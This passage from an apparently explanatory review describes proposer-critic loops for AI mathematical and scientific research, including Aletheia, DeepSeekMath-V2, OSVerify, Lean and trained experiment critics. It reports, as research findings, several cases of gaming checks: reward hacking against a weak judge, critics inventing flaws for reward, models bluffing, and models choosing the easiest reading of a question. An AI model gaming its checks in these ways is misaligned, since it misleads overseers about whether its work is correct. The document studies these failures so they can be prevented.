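The program accepts a solution only if the grader passes it all five times. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 80 of 100 wrong proofs contain slips that the grader misses 30 per cent of the time, and the other 20 contain errors that it misses 95 per cent of the time. A single check would approve 43 of them (24 + 19). Five independent checks would approve about 16, nearly all from the second group. The rule also rejects some correct proofs. A correct proof with a 90 per cent chance of passing each check would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time.

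With each of three models, the pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

| Model | Baseline score | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The baselines come from MathArena, an independent evaluation project. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose the most promising one for human graders. The baselines already include some judging by the model itself, and the improvement comes from criticism, revision and further attempts. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, and the model alone scored 57.7 per cent.

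The pipeline also gives the model more reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 in one call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 gives it a second token budget, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement there, before any grading. They also repeated the whole procedure to obtain a correct solution. They did not measure the grader's error rates, though in their experience it seldom missed a critical error. The results show that one model can fill every role in a successful loop, but they don't show how much of the success is due to the critic.

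### Three roles on Gemini Deep Think

Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, each of which makes its own series of calls to a Gemini base model. It builds on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, show where each verdict sends a candidate:

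| Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|
| Correct | The program outputs the solution |
| Minor fixes needed | The reviser edits it, and the verifier checks the new version |
| Critically flawed | The generator starts again |

Aletheia has a preset limit on the number of attempts. It writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical English, and can use Google Search and web browsing to check the literature.

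The verifier is separate because the developers found that the model, when given a finished solution without the reasoning behind it, recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it cannot solve a problem, or the long reasoning may mislead the model by making a wrong solution look more probable than it would on its own. The second explanation fits the blind spot that Tsui measured, although Song found only a small benefit from a fresh context in reviews of code and text.

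On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 olympiad-style problems graded by people, Aletheia scored 93 per cent without tools. It answered 29 of the problems and scored 96 per cent on those. A newer base model raised the overall score to 95 per cent in February 2026. On FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60 per cent of the problems, and more than 82 per cent of those answers were correct. One of the design's main purposes is to let Aletheia return no answer, because experts have little time to check proofs.

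### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 questions the site listed as open. Mathematicians then graded the answers that the verifier had accepted.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer returned | 488 |
| Answer returned, but experts could not settle whether it was correct | 12 |
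| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, but a solution already existed in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new, for all or part of the problem | 4 |

Of the 200 verifier-approved answers that experts could grade, 63 were technically correct, a precision of 31.5 per cent. Only 13 answered the question Erdős meant, which lowers the precision to 6.5 per cent. Experts had to read about 15 approved answers for each one that solved the intended problem.

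A critic need not be especially bad to produce precision this low. The critic in the earlier worked example accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If it were paired with a proposer that is right on only 2 per cent of problems, it would accept about 218 of 700 answers, and 5.8 per cent of those would be correct. These figures happen to be close to the real ones, but Aletheia's actual error rates can't be inferred from them because its loop revises and retries. A tolerable false acceptance rate becomes a serious problem when nearly all candidates are wrong, as is usually the case when a system searches for new results.

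The 50 misread problems are a different kind of failure. Feng and colleagues observed that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see immediately that it wasn't intended. A verifier that reads the question the same way will judge the proof valid and approve it. This looks like a shared error, and checking the proof's steps more strictly would not remove it.

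The verifier also missed wrong citations. With web access, the model rarely invented papers, but it still attributed results to real papers that did not contain them. In one answer it cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" on prime factors that the paper does not include.

Novelty was even harder to establish. Of the nine known results, Aletheia found five in the literature and produced proofs for the other four, for which people later discovered earlier proofs. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of the same 13 results as new and eight as known, while Feng and colleagues call their own classification an upper bound on novelty. Their experts thought none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, though one led to a paper after people and AI generalised it.

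### FirstProof

FirstProof is a set of ten problems from the unpublished work of eleven mathematicians, who released them on 5 February 2026 and posted their solutions eight days later. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia twice, with a different Gemini base model each time. The last column gives the expert votes for the better answer.

| Problem | Run A | Run B | Experts who judged it correct |
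|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct by majority | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | 2 of 2 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No answer | No answer | – |

Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, counting the better of its two answers to each. Of the 12 answers it returned, nine were correct by majority judgement, a far higher share than on the Erdős problems. But choosing the better answer took human expertise. A user with only run A would have received six proofs, two of them unsound, with no indication of which two. On the other four problems, Aletheia either reported "No solution found" or returned nothing within the time limit.

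*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes this first round as an informal experiment that its organisers did not grade. The verdicts come from mathematicians the Google team consulted, some affiliated with the company. "Correct" meant publishable after minor revisions, and the mathematicians disagreed on problem 8 about how much detail that requires.

Gemini 3 Deep Think gave every answer a second check. The prompt told it to act as a journal reviewer and return one of three verdicts, CORRECT, FIXABLE or WRONG, with a full corrected version if the answer was fixable. It rejected run B's answer to problem 3. It judged run A's proof for problem 7 fixable and rewrote it, but the rewritten proof was still critically flawed.

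That proof depended on the Euler characteristic, a whole number that describes the shape of a space. If a symmetry swaps the points of a space in pairs and leaves none fixed, merging each pair should halve this number, so the original number should be even. The rule holds only under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. The organisers had mentioned this fallacy in their comments on the problem, yet neither the verifier nor the reviewer caught it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, also struggled to formulate a precise refutation, because explicit counterexamples are scarce on the web and the model could not recall one.

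Human judgements changed too. Three experts approved run A's proof for problem 8 after a quick reading, but closer examination later revealed gaps. The team first guessed that run B's proof for problem 7 was wrong, then found that it was right.

### How much of the gain comes from the critic

Some of Aletheia's progress comes from improvements in its base model. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the computation Deep Think needed for a given score on IMO-ProofBench fell about a hundredfold. Feng and colleagues describe the base model in the Erdős study as substantially weaker than the one they had a few months later, so the better precision on FirstProof cannot be credited to the critic alone.

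Extra computation accounts for another part. Deep Think without the Aletheia loop reached about 90 per cent on the olympiad problems when it could think for longer, but its gains eventually levelled off. Aletheia reached 93 per cent with the same base model and less computation. On the doctoral-level exercises, Luong and Mirrokni's chart shows Aletheia at about 46 per cent and the best Deep Think run at about 38. The loop therefore improves on what longer thinking achieved, but its advantage over a single model with ample computation is much smaller than the gap between pipeline and baseline in Huang and Yang's results.

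The most direct comparison uses the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved as intended. Deep Think, which uses the same base model, solved eight of them with about twice as much computation per problem. It also reproduced the AI's contribution to three of five research papers with a similar total amount of computation. Both tests favour Aletheia because they include only tasks on which it had succeeded, and Deep Think might have solved some of the other 687 Erdős problems.

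Both comparisons also remove the whole loop at once, so they cannot separate the effects of the verifier, the reviser and the fresh starts that follow a rejection. Stechly and colleagues found that most of the benefit in their puzzles came from repeated guesses and a reliable checker. Testing whether the same holds for Aletheia would require keeping the number of attempts fixed and replacing the verifier, for example with random rejection or a model from another family.

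### Rethlas, Danus and OSVerify

Academic groups have since built open versions of the loop. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe Rethlas, in which a generation agent writes a proof and a verification agent checks it, both running on GPT-5.4 by default. Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the generator keeps its notes and failed attempts across rounds, while the verifier starts afresh each time and sees only the proof and its references. The verifier accepts a proof only if it finds no critical errors and no gaps.

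Rethlas took about 45 minutes to settle a question that the algebraist D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. It constructed a ring that has one completeness property but lacks a stronger one. The verifier accepted the proof, and a formal check later confirmed the result. Liu reports that Rethlas also found a correct argument for a question about algebraic groups, where GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof. But the accepted version contained a faulty citation. Rethlas must quote every outside theorem in full, and the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. It instead cited a survey that gave only part of the theorem and omitted the assertion that the proof used.

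Danus extends the loop to a group of agents. A main agent assigns small problems to three to nine workers, and a fresh instance of the verifier judges each claim. Accepted claims enter a shared graph of facts, and other workers can use them without reading the proofs. Only the verifier can admit a fact, and the software enforces this by controlling which tools each agent can call. On one problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), Rethlas produced three drafts, and its verifier rejected them all. Danus solved it in about five days, with 3,157 accepted facts, 499 of which were needed for the main theorem.

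A chain of that size needs a very reliable critic. If each accepted fact has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability that all 499 are right is about 61 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, that probability falls below 1 per cent. Some false facts may be harmless or easy to repair, and Danus can withdraw a fact and everything that depends on it, but only once the error has been found. Liu lists occasional false acceptances among Danus's limitations and cites them as a reason to build a stricter verifier.

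That verifier, OSVerify, is itself a proposer-critic loop. One agent breaks a proof into parts and proposes possible errors. A second agent examines each one and labels it not real, minor or substantial. The design relies on earlier findings that a model that cannot locate an error can often correct it once told where it is. It also lets the first agent flag doubtful steps, since the second can dismiss false alarms.

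The main test used gpt-oss-120b, chosen because it is weak for the task. Each method could reject at most 5 per cent of the valid proofs. The table shows the resulting false acceptance rates, calculated from the rejection rates Liu gives.

| Method | Undergraduate contest proofs | Hard2Verify benchmark | FirstProof answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
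| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |

A rate of 100 per cent means the single judge could meet the limit only by approving everything. OSVerify also beat voting at every matched token budget, and this result is better evidence for the critic's design than the comparisons with Aletheia. A model can evidently recognise some errors that it repeatedly overlooks if it looks at them one at a time. Still, OSVerify approved 42 per cent of the wrong FirstProof answers. That set has only 35 valid proofs, so the 5 per cent limit allows only one wrongful rejection and the exact figures are fragile. Training the validator for its role further improved two of the three results.

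With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in research papers. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement in number theory, but OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the proof. It also found a mistake in each of 11 preprints that OpenAI had already reviewed internally. Experts confirmed those mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after correction. Liu helped develop the system and selected these cases, so they don't show how often it fails.

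### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics and a proof checker. A person or a language model writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the rules. The result does not depend on how plausible the argument looks, and the kernel shares no training data with the proposer. If the kernel accepts a complete proof that adds no extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the checker itself has a fault.

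This guarantee matters most for proofs that nobody can read in full. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Liu, it came as a reported 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. For Anderson's problem, a second system called Archon turned the Rethlas proof into about 19,000 lines of Lean in about 80 hours of agent time, roughly a hundred times as long as finding the proof took. Archon had to fill gaps in the cited papers, as well as gaps in the Rethlas proof that Rethlas's verifier had let pass.

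The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Lean accepts this small theorem:

```
theorem example_gap (n : Nat) (h : n < n) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

The theorem states that any natural number smaller than itself equals seven. No such number exists, so the theorem is true, and it would be equally true with any other number in place of seven. A proof of a formalized research problem can be just as uninformative if a definition or assumption differs slightly from what the mathematician meant. The solutions to the 50 misread Erdős problems could therefore have passed a formal check if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

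In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Nearly all of their system's translations into Lean compiled, but only 57 to 62 per cent kept the original meaning, even though the system included a language model that compared each translation with the source. Lean cannot make that comparison, so the system still needs a critic. In September 2026, mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement of an OpenAI proof expressed the claim in the accompanying text. The proof concerned a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and came with about 230,000 lines of Lean.

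People can check a statement much faster than a whole proof. Ju and colleagues wrote a simplified specification of Anderson's problem, had a person review it, and used a program to confirm that the formal theorem matched it and relied only on Lean's standard axioms. A reader who trusts Lean then needs to examine only the specification and its definitions. Lean does not check whether a result is new. It would accept a correct formal solution to Erdős problem 397, although that problem is nearly identical to one from China's 2012 olympiad team selection test.

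## Training a critic from the proposer's own base model

Most of the proof critics described so far are general models prompted to act as graders. A developer can also train the proposer's base model to criticise, usually with reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same input, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The trained critic still shares much of the proposer's knowledge, but the reward can add information that the base model lacked, such as an expert's grade or the result of an experiment.

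### DeepSeekMath-V2: a critic for the critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof writer and its critic from one line of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an existing DeepSeek model, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The critic reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, lists the flaws it finds and predicts the score. At first its reward was

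critic reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

where format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, a critic can invent a flaw and still earn the full reward. For example, a proof may deserve 0.5 because it omits a case, and the critic may give it 0.5 for an algebra mistake that isn't there. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the critic's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, between 0 and 1, became a third factor in the critic's reward, so an invented flaw can now cancel the reward for a correct score. The average rating of the critic's reports, as judged by the same meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before.

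The proposer came next. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both parts of the answer:

proposer reward = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

Here s is the critic's score for the proof, s′ is the score the proposer gives itself, and m is the rating of the proposer's self-assessment. The table shows the reward when format and m are both 1.

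| Critic's score | Proposer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw increases the proposer's reward if the critic has found it too. But the critic assigns the score s, not a mathematician. If the critic misses an error in a proof, a proposer that rates the proof 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that rates it perfect receives 1. In these cases, the reward trains the proposer to agree with the critic's mistaken score.

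In each iteration, Shao and colleagues trained the critic, then trained the proposer starting from the critic's weights. The next critic started from a model that combined both skills. The proposer's prompt also contained the critic's scoring rules. In the final contest runs, they used one set of weights to write and check every proof, which makes this critic nearly isomorphic, although its training was highly specialized.

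As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The critic writes many reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes several times on every report that names a flaw. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If the votes confirm no flaw, it receives a 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two iterations, and spot checks showed good agreement with experts. It works because a flaw that a single report would rarely find will probably appear in at least one of many. If every report misses a proof's flaw, the proof is labeled 1, which would train the next critic to accept that flaw.

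### Sixty-four checks per proof

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports checking each proof. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its reports, favoring those with flaws listed, and wrote a revision for every proof-report pair. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs.

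| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 of 120 points on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. On problems it did not fully solve, its own reports usually identified the real flaws.

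Requiring 64 passes is far stricter than requiring five, as Huang and Yang's pipeline does. If each check misses an error 95 per cent of the time, the error usually survives five checks but survives 64 with probability 0.04. An error that each check misses 99.9 per cent of the time still survives 64 with probability 0.94. The critic must also seldom raise false alarms. At one false alarm per hundred checks, a correct proof passes all 64 only 53 per cent of the time. The penalty for invented flaws may therefore matter as much for this search as the critic's ability to find real ones.

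In a procedure that uses less compute, the proposer revises its proof until it gives itself full marks. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, average scores rose substantially as the revision limit increased from zero to seven. The proof the proposer rated best among 32 attempts also scored well above the average attempt. However, the final critic assigned those scores by majority vote, so a flawed proof would count as a success if both the proposer and the critic missed the error. The contest results are better evidence because people graded them.

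### What expert grades add to a base model

Even the contest results don't show how much the critic's training contributed, because Huang and Yang also solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with critics that had only a prompt. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They used about 2,000 expert annotations of university-level proofs to train the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a proof critic, and after each change they tested it on 94 other proofs written by various models. The last column below gives precision, calculated with the earlier formula, for a proposer that is right half the time.

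| Critic | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 76.1% | 48.4% | 0.61 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 32.7% | 0.67 |
| Reward for the explanation as well | 66.1% | 27.9% | 0.70 |
| More expert-annotated, error-prone proofs | 56.8% | 20.2% | 0.74 |
| Added correct proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% | 0.78 |
| Eight checks, all must accept | 79.4% | 15.0% | 0.84 |

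With only 94 proofs, a difference of a few points between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the overall fall in false acceptance from 48.4 to 15.0 per cent is large. At first, training also made the critic reject more correct proofs, because most of the proofs experts had annotated were difficult and contained errors. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions. The finished critic outperformed GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2 per cent of correct proofs and 20.0 per cent of wrong ones. Apart from the gain from the eightfold check, the improvement came from training on experts' judgements.

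Skill at writing proofs does not replace this training. Across 11 models on the same problems, better provers rejected more wrong proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but the strongest also rejected many valid ones, so proving skill correlated only weakly with overall performance as a critic (0.21). Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, accounted for 2 per cent of GPT-5.5's failed proofs but 22 per cent of the errors it missed as a critic. A critic can evidently overlook mistakes it seldom makes, so shared errors do not explain every false acceptance.

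### Predicting whether an experiment will help

Experiments offer a different kind of outside signal. An AI system that improves machine-learning programs can test each idea by training a model and measuring the result, but these runs are expensive, and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that many ideas bring no improvement. The system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) picked the better of two unpublished research ideas 63.6 per cent of the time. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change would improve an existing program.

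In one task, the program is an image classifier with a standard activation function, the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. The proposer suggests a smoother function with three adjustable parameters. Two more model calls produce the code and a neutral summary that leaves out the proposer's arguments for its idea. The critic compares the old and new approaches using a fixed list of criteria for the task and predicts "improve", "tie" or "lose".

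Bai and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-35B, on experiments that had already been run, with ideas and code by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote eight example critiques of each experiment without knowing the outcome, and the researchers kept one whose prediction was right. If all eight were wrong, they ruled out the most common wrong answer and asked for eight more. If those were wrong too, they revealed the outcome and asked for reasoning that led to it. The two models first learned to imitate about 11,000 of these critiques. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on another 15,500 experiments, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

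In this last stage, the smaller critic's accuracy rose from 55.6 to 60.7 per cent with the fixed criteria. The accuracy of a version that could reason freely fell from 54.6 to 40.3 per cent, as its analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts.

Bai and colleagues then used each critic to choose ideas in a search where Gemini was the proposer. Gemini suggested 16 ideas in each round, and only the one the critic chose was tested in an experiment. Every method could run 30 experiments per task. The second column shows accuracy on 1,500 separate test cases, and the others show average scores after the search.

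| Critic | Correct predictions | Score, all tasks | Score, tasks outside critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.8 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging its own ideas | 46.6% | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 41.3% | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, trained | 60.7% | 41.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, untrained | 36.4% | 39.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, trained | 63.3% | 41.4 | 34.2 |

The test set exaggerates Gemini's weakness, because in about two thirds of the cases all eight of its first critiques had failed. When the cases are weighted by how common they were in the original data, the trained critics still lead, but by less: Gemini scores about 51 per cent and they score 63 and 65. Since the critics outscored Gemini, whose critiques they had imitated, they probably learned from the outcomes as well as from its reasoning. In the search itself, training the critics added about two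 points.

### Using split votes to decide when to run an experiment

In that search, the critic and proposer came from different families. Bai and colleagues also trained new proposers from the same two Qwen models and paired each with the trained critic of the same size, so the two shared a base model but not their final weights. The proposer received +1 for an idea that improved the program and −1 for any other idea. The critic could supply this reward in place of an experiment if its votes were consistent enough.

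For each idea, the critic makes 16 separate predictions. Its uncertainty is

u = 1 − (votes for the most common prediction ÷ 16)

If 11 of the 16 predictions are "improve", three are "tie" and two are "lose", then u = 1 − 11/16 = 0.31. The system settles the reward by majority vote only if u is below 0.25, so here it runs the experiment.

| Votes for the most common prediction | Uncertainty | Source of the reward |
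|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00 | Critic |
| 13 | 0.19 | Critic |
| 12 | 0.25 | Experiment |
| 11 | 0.31 | Experiment |

Disagreement here serves only to allocate experiments. Whether it can also produce new ideas is a separate question, which a later section takes up.

On the test cases, this threshold sent about 30 per cent of ideas to an experiment, including about 70 per cent of those the critic had misjudged. If the critic is wrong about 37 ideas in 100, roughly 26 of those errors go to an experiment and 11 remain among the 70 ideas that the critic decides alone. The rule cannot catch an error that the critic repeats in nearly all 16 samples, because it detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next.

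Each proposer had a budget of 10,000 experiments. Testing every idea used it up in about 40 training steps of 256 ideas each. With the critic, only 36.3 per cent of ideas needed an experiment, so the same budget lasted about 110 steps.

| Average score of the proposer | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.75 | 18.67 |
| Trained with an experiment for every idea | 19.57 | 19.29 |
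| Trained with the critic and selected experiments | 25.21 | 24.55 |

The critic replaced about 18,000 experiments in each run, but the critics' training data came from about 37,500 experiments, some of which Bai and colleagues discarded to balance the outcomes. Testing every idea for 110 steps with both models would have taken about 56,000 experiments, while collecting the critics' data and doing the two shorter runs took about 57,500. The critics therefore save experiments only if they are reused. These totals also exclude the compute the critics used to write 16 critiques per idea.

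The comparison fixes the number of experiments but not the number of training steps, so it shows the value of additional updates with mostly correct rewards. It does not show that the critic's reward is better than a measurement. Both models gain a similar amount on average, but in different fields. The smaller proposer improved most in time-series forecasting, from 11.9 to 31.0, while the larger one declined slightly in that field.

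In a further test, the larger critic supplied every reward and no experiments ran during the proposer's training. Performance still generally rose over 160 steps on the two tasks examined. A critic can apparently learn enough from past experiments to guide a proposer for a while without new ones.

### When the proposer outgrows its critic

Training changes a proposer's ideas and mistakes, so a critic trained on its earlier work may not recognise the new ones. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a proposer and critic from the same base model. The proposer attempts a task in a simulated environment, then tries again using the critic's comments. An outside evaluator scores both attempts, and the critic's reward depends on the improvement. The table gives results for the base model Qwen3-4B.

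| Environment | Proposer trained without a critic | Critic trained alongside | Critic frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 91.3 | 85.8 |
| Simulated science experiments | 79.1 | 82.9 | 68.6 |
| Questions that require web search | 33.3 | 47.3 | 40.3 |

In household tasks and science experiments, using a frozen critic gave worse results than using no critic. The frozen critic apparently kept its initial weights, so it may have done badly partly because it never learned to criticise. But in the shopping environment it did well early on and fell behind later, which could be explained by a change in the proposer's errors.

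A proposer can also learn to exploit a fixed critic. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that a proposer trained on an arithmetic puzzle did so within a few hundred updates, even with better critics, unless the critic kept training on the proposer's current work. In other settings, a more accurate critic can delay or prevent the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the scores GPT-4o-mini gave to a model trained against it rose much faster than an independent panel's, but when the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was used instead, its scores and the panel's rose together.

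Retraining the critic on its own verdicts may not keep it reliable as the proposer changes. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) examined an image generator that judged whether its pictures matched the prompt. As the generator changed, the correlation between a frozen copy's verdicts and those of outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then retrained the judge five times on its own labels. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. A judge that shared the generator's changing weights did worse still, because updates meant for the generator also damaged its judgement. Locking the judge after a short warm-up and scoring one picture in 16 with outside models repaired much of the loss.

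DeepSeekMath-V2 also used labels from its own critic in its last two iterations, apparently without such a decline. Each label was based on many reports and confirmation votes, and the critic was first trained on expert grades. Images and proofs also differ too much for one result to predict the other. Still, the image experiment suggests that periodic human checks are needed even when automatic labels have agreed with experts so far.

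Bai and colleagues saw a mild version of the same shift. The critic's votes split on 36.3 per cent of the new proposers' ideas, compared with about 30 per cent of the test cases, which contained Gemini's ideas. Under the rule, the additional split votes led to more experiments, but unfamiliar ideas on which the critic was consistently wrong would not.

Bai and colleagues also tried updating the critic during a search, using experiments that the search had to run anyway. In one method, a copy of the critic was given the measured scores, and the critic was trained to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. This improved the final result in all eight combinations of four tasks and two model sizes. Rewarding the critic for correct predictions helped in only four of the eight. They suggest that this is because most new ideas fail as the program gets better, so a critic can be right most of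 the time by predicting failure for everything, which doesn't help choose the next experiment.

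## Changing the critic's prompt: SCALAR and VerifyAgent

Rewriting a critic's prompt, for example to tell it to be harsh, patient or skeptical, takes less compute than training new weights. If a same-model critic fails mainly because it takes the proposer's point of view, new instructions might be enough to change that. Two 2026 projects tested this idea in research settings. SCALAR varied the critic's tone on physics problems, and VerifyAgent gave two copies of one model opposite instructions for judging research hypotheses.

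### Three physics problems and sixty prompt combinations

In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) built SCALAR from three agents. The proposer solves a graduate-level problem, the critic comments on the draft, and a separate judge scores each draft out of 100. Correctness is worth up to 50 points, and rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency are worth up to ten each. A draft passes if its final answer matches the textbook's, its total is at least 80 and its correctness score is at least 40. The loop ends when a draft passes, when the score stagnates, or after four drafts (five in one of the three model pairings).

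Two of the three problems come from quantum field theory, the framework of particle physics. One is to find how strongly a field's values are correlated at two points that no light signal can connect. The other is to find how long a heavy particle lasts before it decays into two lighter ones. The third problem comes from string theory and is to find how certain operators behave when coordinates are rescaled.

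Each proposer prompt combined a level of expertise (expert, student or unspecified) with a reasoning style (meticulous, physically intuitive, skeptical or unspecified), giving 12 personas. The critic's prompt had five versions. The adversarial critic challenged every claim, the strict critic flagged each error and gave the correct form, the pedagogical critic asked leading questions, and the lenient critic stressed what was right and accepted partial progress. The fifth version prescribed no style. Niarchos and colleagues ran each of the 60 combinations 15 times with each pairing of models, for a total of 900 runs per pairing.

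The table shows how often the judge, QwQ-32B, passed runs and whether the critic's style affected the average score. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if style had no effect.

| Proposer and critic | Field correlation | Particle lifetime | String theory | Effect of critic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B in both roles | 64.7% | 90.7% | 41.7% | p = 0.61 |
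| DeepSeek-R1 8B, with the 70B model as critic | 69.0% | 54.3% | 34.0% | p = 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as critic | 88.0% | 86.6% | 30.9% | p = 0.0009 |

With DeepSeek-R1 70B in both roles, the mean score rose from 67.3 for the first draft to 80.7 for the last. Neither the critic's style nor the proposer's persona made a detectable difference, even when the prompt told the model it was an expert in theoretical physics. The 12 persona averages lay between 69.4 and 74.1, about the spread expected from chance alone (p = 0.99).

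Feedback style did matter for Haiku, a smaller model guided by a stronger one. Its average scores were higher with pedagogical, lenient or unstyled feedback than with strict or adversarial feedback, but the share of runs that passed did not differ reliably between styles (p = 0.27). Niarchos and colleagues link the effect on scores to the unequal pairing. But the 8B DeepSeek model also had a much larger critic, and the effect there was not significant, so inequality alone can't explain it.

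The Haiku test was also more sensitive. It covered only the two field-theory problems, on which Haiku passed about equally often. The 70B test pooled three problems with pass rates from 42 to 91 per cent, and such large differences in difficulty can hide a small effect of style. A run's average score also includes the first draft, which the proposer writes before it receives any criticism. Many of the 70B model's runs on the particle problem passed on that draft, so the critic's style could not affect them. The result rules out a large benefit from changing the critic's tone, but not a small one.

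The choice of judge could matter more than the choice of style. On the string theory problem, QwQ-32B passed about 31 per cent of Haiku's runs, while Sonnet passed about 1 per cent of them. Niarchos and colleagues reviewed unusual cases by hand and found QwQ's scores broadly consistent with their own reading. They also had other models rescore the dialogues. These scores also rose during the loop, but they did not always rank the models in the same order.

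### A critic with the answer key

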